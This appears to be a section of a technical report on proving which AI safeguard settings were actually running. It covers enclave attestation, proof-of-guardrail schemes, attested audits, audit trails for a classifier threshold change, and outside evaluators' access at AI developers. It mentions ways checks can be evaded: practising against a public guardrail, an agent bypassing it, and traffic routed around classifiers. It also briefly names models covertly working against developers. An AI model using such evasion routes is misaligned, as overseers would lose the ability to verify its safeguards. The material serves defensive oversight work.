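| In the software that the processor measures at start-up | Yes |
| In a file that the measured software checks against a measured hash | Yes |
| In a database that the server reads later | Only if the server measures the value when it loads it |
| In the request from the user's device | No, although the server can sign a hash of the request |
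| On another server that decides where requests go | Only if that server provides its own attestation |

### Proof that a guardrail ran

An attestation made at start-up shows what a server was ready to do, but not what it did with a given request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces a new attestation for each answer. The method is meant to let an AI agent's developer prove, without revealing the agent's instructions, that a particular guardrail was running. A guardrail here is a program that checks the agent's inputs, actions and answers.

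The enclave first loads a public program that contains the guardrail and its settings, and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and all its inputs and outputs have to pass through the public program. If m is the measurement, x the user's message, r the answer and k the hardware's signing key, the attestation is

d = H(x, r)

σ = (m, d, Sign(k, (m, d)))

The user compares m with the expected measurement of the public program and recomputes d from the conversation. If Ana's threshold were among the guardrail's settings, a valid attestation would tie the answer to a threshold of 0.95.

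The researchers built this with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and an agent based on GPT-5.1. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the verification detected every change. Running the guardrail and generating answers took 25% to 38% longer than without the enclave. Producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as one that could run the agent normally, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory. The ordinary server cost about one cent an hour, so this ratio would be a poor guide to the costs of a large model.

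Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". In their tests, Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a public dataset. The guardrail is also public, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so the researchers suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the developer.

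The proof also covers only part of the guardrail. In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside provider's servers, and the enclave contained only the code that called it and acted on the result. If the provider had replaced Llama Guard with a weaker classifier, the measurement would have stayed the same. The researchers let users decide whether to trust such providers. A company that wanted to attest to Ana's threshold would need to put the classifier in an enclave too, because a threshold of 0.95 means little unless users know which classifier produced the score.

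In their demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, the researchers left the user's message out of d, so the attestation proves that the public program handled the answer, but not which question the program answered. Unless d includes x, a dishonest developer could get the agent to produce a harmless answer to one question and present it, with a valid attestation, as the answer to another.

### Attested test results

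Enclaves can also link a safety test result to the model tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a developer won't share its model and an auditor won't share its test questions. Both load their encrypted files into an enclave whose software they have checked. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test program and questions. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave confirms that it has loaded a model with the same hash and signs a statement linking the model, prompt, answer and test result.

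The researchers tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 with the uncompressed model on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Nitro Enclaves required an ordinary processor, which made the work about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave slightly more than doubled that cost. The enclave was also about a hundred times slower than the graphics chip, at 1.84 tokens a second.

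Newer hardware reduces this penalty. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, combine an Intel enclave with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics chip that can attest to its own configuration. Their software can attest to training, compression, tests and whole chat sessions, and it made common operations less than 11% slower. They aimed for low overhead compared with an enclave that doesn't record these facts, so the figure probably excludes the slowdown from the enclave itself.

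Training and test data can be too large for an enclave's memory, so programs read items from an outside disk in random order. An ordinary hash of the items would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which gives the same result for the same items in any order. The enclave updates this hash each time it reads an item, so if someone alters an item on the disk, the final hash no longer matches.

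For Ana's change, a company could attest to the test on 1,000 stored harmful requests. The statement would contain hashes of the classifier, the requests and the threshold, along with the result of 40 new misses. Ben could then be confident that the report he read came from the proposed setting and not from an easier test. The threshold has to be hashed because otherwise the company could test the classifier at 0.80 and run it at 0.95, and the classifier's hash would match in both cases.

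### Requests that never reach the enclave

Even perfect attestation of Anthropic's biological classifiers would not have stopped the flag that kept contractors' conversations away from them. The classifier's enclave would have produced valid evidence for every request it received and none for the 133 million exchanges that bypassed it. To prevent this, the server running the main model would have to refuse any request without a signed result from the classifier and attest that it has this rule. Tinfoil's router and model servers already form a similar chain, in which each enclave checks the next before passing on any data.

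The client also has to check the attestation and reject any server without a valid one. An iPhone will not send a request to an unlisted server, but an AI company's web page runs code that the company could change. If most users never check, the company could run a few attested servers for the auditor and send everyone else to ordinary ones. An auditor can reduce this risk by collecting attestations from real users' sessions, if the company offers them with every answer.

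### Trust in the hardware

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware and organisations behind it. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the enclave correctly and protect the signing key. The designs based on Intel and NVIDIA chips require trust in those manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the secret model or test questions.

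In 2025 and 2026, researchers published further physical attacks on enclaves, in which somebody with access to a server's hardware interferes with its protections. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports the technology, says the technology's hardware protections have a "demonstrated shelf life". Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude from their analysis physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

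For most outsiders, a physical attack is harder than stealing Ana's password. The risk is more serious if the auditor suspects the AI company and the company owns the data centre, because company staff can work on a server undisturbed. If they extracted a signing key, they could attest to a threshold of 0.80 while another machine answered requests at 0.95. Renting servers from an independent cloud provider would help, since the company would then need the provider's cooperation or a way around the provider's security.

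Apple tries to make tampering difficult to hide. It photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors its checks when the servers reach the data centre. In Google's data centres, Apple keeps an append-only record of the hardware. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers. In an assurance report published by Apple (2026), Ernst & Young examined the company's claims about its controls over setting up these servers, covering the year to April 2026. Users still have to rely on Apple's word, but these measures mean that more people or suppliers would have to be compromised or dishonest to produce a false attestation.

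### Fast-changing safeguards at a large developer

Large AI developers have other reasons to build enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is researching and building the technology to protect its models' weights and users' data. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that other leading developers will want it for the same two reasons. Neither purpose requires a company to attest to its prompts or thresholds, but attesting to them would be much cheaper for a company that already had enclaves.

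Engineering advice favors keeping safeguards out of the measured software. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends that this software be a general program that loads and runs models and may rarely need to change. All parties must be able to inspect its source code, and it can't contain secrets, because someone could extract them from the finished file. It is therefore the wrong place for confidential filter rules or for system prompts that staff may need to edit at short notice.

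Each new version of the program also takes work. Other parties should be able to rebuild it and get the same file, or analyse the finished file to confirm that it matches the source. The company must then configure the system that holds the keys to the model's weights to accept the new version. It must also withdraw permission from old versions, or an attacker could run one with a known flaw to get at the weights. Repeating this for every threshold change would be slow, and engineers might leave old versions approved to save time.

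A better approach would be to keep the program fixed and have it measure the safeguards as it loads them. For Ana's change, this could work as follows:

1. The company builds a public program that accepts a configuration bundle only with the required approvals and proof that it is in the transparency log. The processor measures this program at start-up.
2. At 14:40 on 3 March, the program receives Ana's encrypted bundle, checks it and adds its hash to the spare register.
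3. The program creates a new signing key and asks the processor for an attestation covering the program, the register and the public half of the key.
4. The program signs a short record of each request with the new key, including the threshold, the classifier's score and the action it took.

Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* proposes the same principle for certificate authorities. A measured program applies a policy, and the policy's hash accompanies the evidence of each decision. Policy writers can then change the policy without replacing the program.

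The spare register would also expose brief changes. If an engineer loaded a bundle with 0.99 and restored 0.95 two minutes later, the register's value would reflect both changes. A reconciler could miss them between checks, but an auditor who recomputed the value from the list of approved bundles would get a different result. Restarting the server clears the register, so the company would need to log an attestation before each planned restart and explain any crashes.

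Signing each request with the program's key would take much less time than signing it with the processor's. A processor attestation takes about a tenth of a second, so attesting 100 million requests a day would take 10 million seconds, enough to occupy 116 machines around the clock. An ordinary signature with the program's key takes well under a millisecond. The processor would then need to make only one attestation for each server whenever the configuration changed, plus any that clients requested with a new random number.

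The same scheme would cover prompts if the signed record also included a hash of the rendered prompt, which contains any instructions that code outside the enclave added.

The largest models are the hardest to cover because they run on many graphics chips at once, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of the connections between those chips out of their design. Apple's expansion suggests that enclaves can now handle demanding models at scale, although Apple worked with Google and NVIDIA and controls the software on its users' devices. A company could start with its safety classifiers, which are smaller and may fit on one chip. It could then attest to Ana's threshold years before it could attest to everything the main model runs on, as long as the main model's servers refused requests that the classifier hadn't scored.

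## Could an auditor reconstruct who changed a safeguard, when and with whose approval?

In April, a user complains that Ana's company answered a dangerous request on 3 March, and the company calls in an auditor. If the company has used the mechanisms described so far, the auditor can follow hashes and signatures from that answer back to Ana's commit and Ben's approval. This trail is strong evidence even if an employee is dishonest, but if the company itself is dishonest, the trail is only as reliable as whatever someone outside the company had already saved in March.

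### From one answer back to its approval

The auditor should start with the request's record, because it may show immediately whether the threshold change let the request through. This request scored 0.87 at 14:41, so it got through only because the threshold had risen. A request scoring 0.60 would have got through under either threshold, and the auditor could have skipped Ana's change and investigated why the classifier gave such a low score.

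The auditor opens the records in this order:

| Record | What the auditor finds | What follows | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request record | 14:41, server 3, score 0.87, threshold 0.95, answered | The new threshold let this request through | The auditor knows only which threshold the server should have used |
| 2. Hash of the deployed bundle | Server 3 had used bundle 7c1e...40a9 since 14:40 | The threshold matches a released file | Somebody may have typed 0.95 straight into the server |
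| 3. Build provenance | The builder made that bundle from commit e83b...17d2 at 14:12 | The file came from the main branch | The auditor has to rebuild the bundle from each likely commit and compare hashes |
| 4. Commit | One line changed from 0.80 to 0.95, with a signature from Ana's key | Somebody with access to Ana's key made the change | At best, the platform's upload record gives an account name |
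| 5. Approval | At 14:05, Ben's key signed the hash of the same files | Ben's key approved 0.95 and not another number | The auditor has only the platform's database and Ben's memory |
| 6. Log checkpoint | Outside witnesses countersigned the log at 14:30, with this release in it | The release existed on 3 March | The company could have written all the other records in April |

An auditor can link the records by matching hashes. The hash of the bundle on the server matches the one in the provenance, the provenance identifies a commit, and the hash of that commit's top folder matches the one Ben signed. A mismatch helps the auditor locate a change. For example, if the folder's hash differs from the one Ben signed, somebody changed the files between his approval and the merge.

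The checkpoint dates only what the company put in the log. If the entry contained only the bundle's hash, the bundle must have existed by 14:30, but Ben could still have signed his approval in April. The entry should therefore also include hashes of the provenance and the approval.

The witnesses' time is also the only one in the table that doesn't come from the company's own clocks. The auditor could defend the finding that somebody using Ana's key raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, that somebody using Ben's key approved exactly those files by 14:30 on 3 March, and that, according to the company's servers, the change took effect at 14:40. To link the keys to people, the auditor has to compare the key list with the staff list and talk to Ana and Ben. Unless they wrote down their reasons for wanting the change, the auditor can learn those only from them.

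### The same evidence against four falsifiers

In the next table, a mechanism "holds" if the falsifier can't get a false account past an auditor who makes the check. The thief has Ana's password but not her signing key.

| Mechanism | Thief with Ana's password | Ana alone | Carla, the administrator | The whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Hold if the branch accepts only staff keys | Link the change to her key | Stop her signing as Ana, but not moving a branch | Fail, because staff can sign a new history |
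| Approvals that cover the exact files | Hold unless the thief also has Ben's key | Hold | Hold if a second owner must sign rule changes | Fail, because Ben can sign again |
| Build provenance | Exposes a swapped file | Exposes a swapped file if she can't alter the build | Fails if she runs the builder | Fails unless an outsider runs the builder |
| Request records | Hold | Hold | Fail if she can edit them | Fail |
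| Log with checkpoints kept inside the company | Holds | Holds | Fails if she can reach every copy | Fails |
| Log with checkpoints held outside | Holds | Holds | Holds for entries made before the checkpoint | Holds for entries made before the checkpoint |
| Commitments in that log | Add only secrecy | Add only secrecy | Add only secrecy | Fix one value per setting, if the log forbids duplicates |
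| Hardware attestation | Exposes an unapproved bundle | Exposes an unapproved bundle | Holds if she can't log in to the enclave | Holds only if clients checked it at the time and nobody tampered with the chips |

Signatures made with staff keys, approvals that cover the exact files and a record of each request are enough to protect the history against the thief or Ana, without outside help. Ana can still openly propose a bad threshold and persuade Ben to approve it, but the history will then be accurate.

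Carla can falsify more if she runs more of the systems. If she administers only the repository, she also has to make the builder, the log and the request records match her version. If she administers all of them, the main obstacle left is Ana's and Ben's signatures, which she can't forge. She can still delete request records or point the main branch at an older signed commit. Emailing the log's checkpoint to the company's lawyers every day would expose any change she made to older log entries, unless she also controls their mailbox.

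The lawyers' copy is no use if the company is lying. If the company has Ana and Ben sign a false history in April and rebuilds the other records to match, a checkpoint the auditor saved in March will show that the log was rewritten, but not what it originally contained. The auditor can prove that the threshold was 0.95 only if somebody kept Ana's original entry with its proof, or an attested answer from that afternoon.

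A saved checkpoint of the log won't reveal that the company logged a false threshold from the start. To detect that, an auditor needs evidence that was collected from the running service at the time, such as an attestation that a client checked or the results of an outsider's daily test requests.

Falsifying the history requires several people to cooperate. If Ana and Ben keep their signing keys on hardware devices, the company can't sign as them without their help. Either of them might later tell an auditor what happened, so interviews are most useful where the cryptography is weakest.

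### A framework for keeping the records together

With the single trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, nobody would have to assemble these records after a complaint. For Ana's change, the trail could contain these events:

- "Approval" records Ben's decision, his reasons, what it applies to and any conditions, with a link to supporting documents such as the test report.
- "ServingConfigChanged" records the new setting. The paper uses this type for changes to prompt templates, feature flags and other settings that affect a running service.
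- "DeploymentCompleted" and "RolloutChanged" record when the release went live and which users it reached.
- "GuardrailTriggered" records that a safeguard acted on a request.
- "IncidentOpened" records the complaint in April.

Two other types cover formal statements, such as a claim that testing is complete, and waivers, which allow a limited exception to a normal control.

The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters send events from the company's existing tools, and people enter their own decisions separately. The storage layer adds each event to an append-only record. The use layer lets an auditor check the hashes, filter the events for one deployment, compare two dates and export a selection. The company can also log those exports to record who inspected what.

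All events share a few fields, including the time, the actor and identifiers for the model and the deployment, so an auditor can connect Ben's approval to the release at 14:40. An industry could add its own rules, such as the paper's example that an approval must come before any completed deployment. A program could then flag every release without prior approval. If another company supplied the classifier, that company could share signed references and hashes without handing over its internal logs.

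The proof of concept is a small Python library that automatically records training runs and stores a hash of each request to a running model and each response from it. A command-line tool prompts users for the details of approvals, waivers and statements. All of these records go into one hash-chained text file. The researchers built the library to show that their design is feasible and don't present it as a full governance platform. They describe the overhead as modest but give no timings.

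The library's request records couldn't settle the complaint about Ana's change without more work, because they don't include a classifier score or the active threshold. An engineer would also have to write the code that reports a new threshold. Approvals are weak evidence too, because the tool doesn't sign the entry, so Ana could type Ben's name as the decision's owner.

### What outside evaluators can see in 2026

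Since October 2026, Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish.

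These terms are better than the previous ones. For a review under the older arrangement, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

Redaction can still remove most of what a reader would want to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. An evaluator reporting on Ana's change under such terms might confirm that a valid approval existed but leave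 out the threshold. If the company had published a commitment to the threshold in March, a second evaluator could later confirm having seen the same number.

OpenAI has also loosened its terms. Its earlier contracts, which it excerpted in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), required outside testers to get written approval before publishing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a blog post by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of their work, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot.

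| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, samples of training and test runs, and monitoring records |
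| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documentation |

None of these descriptions mentions the history of system prompts, filter rules or thresholds. OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive includes source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation. Source code might include a repository's commits, but not necessarily the approvals or the record of what the servers loaded. The first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use, so a threshold for public users would be outside that focus. METR's access at Anthropic is broader, but comparing it with the risk-assessment team's access doesn't show whether METR can open the approval history of a classifier's settings.

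There is a good case for including safeguard configuration in an external audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, citing as an example whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. The flag that kept Anthropic's biological classifiers from running on contractor traffic caused a failure of this kind, which testing the model alone would not have revealed.

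Some of the OpenAI terms would suit an audit of safeguards. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. An auditor with that right could ask for the approvals behind one threshold and report a refusal. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

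The limits on interviews are more of a problem. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If Ben admitted approving Ana's change without opening it, an assessor under these terms couldn't publish that on his word alone. Signed records showing that he approved 40 changes within ten minutes would be independent evidence.

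In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises the assessors' narrow access and points out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

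Short visits leave another gap. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month pilot, and an assessor who arrives in December can't have saved a checkpoint in March. Assessors could save one on their first day and arrange to receive a new one every day after they leave. A checkpoint reveals no settings, so the company would have little reason to redact it. The agreement would have to permit this explicitly.

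### Urgent fixes, blame and unread records

Requiring a second person's approval can delay an urgent repair. When OpenAI's staff edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night in 2025, a second reviewer might well have been asleep. Signing and logging a change takes seconds, so most of the delay comes from waiting for people. A company can let the engineer on duty tighten a safeguard alone and have someone review the change afterwards, using the kind of waiver Ojewale and colleagues describe. For example, an engineer could lower the threshold to 0.60 at 02:10 under a waiver that expires at noon. If nobody has reviewed the change by then, the system should alert a manager but leave the threshold at 0.60.

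This doesn't work as well for repairs that loosen a safeguard. If a faulty classifier blocks doctors' questions about poisoning, waiting for Ben also does harm. Software can't reliably determine whether a reworded prompt will make a model more cautious or less. For these changes the company needs a second reviewer on call, which costs money and still takes some time.

A permanent record of who changed what may make staff afraid to act. If Ana raises a threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 and a harmful request gets through, the history shows that she made the change. Nobody gets the blame if she leaves it at 0.80 and that threshold turns away thousands of harmless questions, because there is no recent change to trace. She may learn to leave strict thresholds alone or to make changes through a shared account. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers,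 and they want access to the logs to be limited and auditable.

An accurate record also protects Ana and Ben, who could use it to prove that they had agreed on 0.95 if the servers had used 0.99. Without one, a company can blame an unnamed employee, as xAI did in February 2025, and outsiders can't check its account. The company can disclose names only to the auditor. It can also record decisions to leave a threshold unchanged, so that somebody is responsible for excessive blocking too. A manager could still use the log to justify firing someone for an honest mistake, so the company needs a written rule about who may read it and for what purpose.

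A company could also keep perfect records and never review them. Suppose it makes 200 safeguard changes in a year, and three of them lack a valid approval. An auditor who opens 20 at random has a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three, and opening 60 raises the chance to 66%. A program can check the signatures on all 200 in seconds, which leaves the auditor time to examine the changes that weakened a safeguard and ask Ben why he accepted 40 new misses.

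The company can also measure its reviewers' attention directly, which it can't do from signatures. It could occasionally propose a threshold that plainly fails the stored tests, block it from reaching the servers, and count how many reviewers approve it.

Nobody yet knows whether audit trails make people more careful. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research how developers, auditors and regulators use such records, and suggest field experiments on whether the availability of audits changes behaviour. A company could run a small experiment by telling half its reviewers that an auditor will read their approvals, then comparing how many planted changes each half catches.
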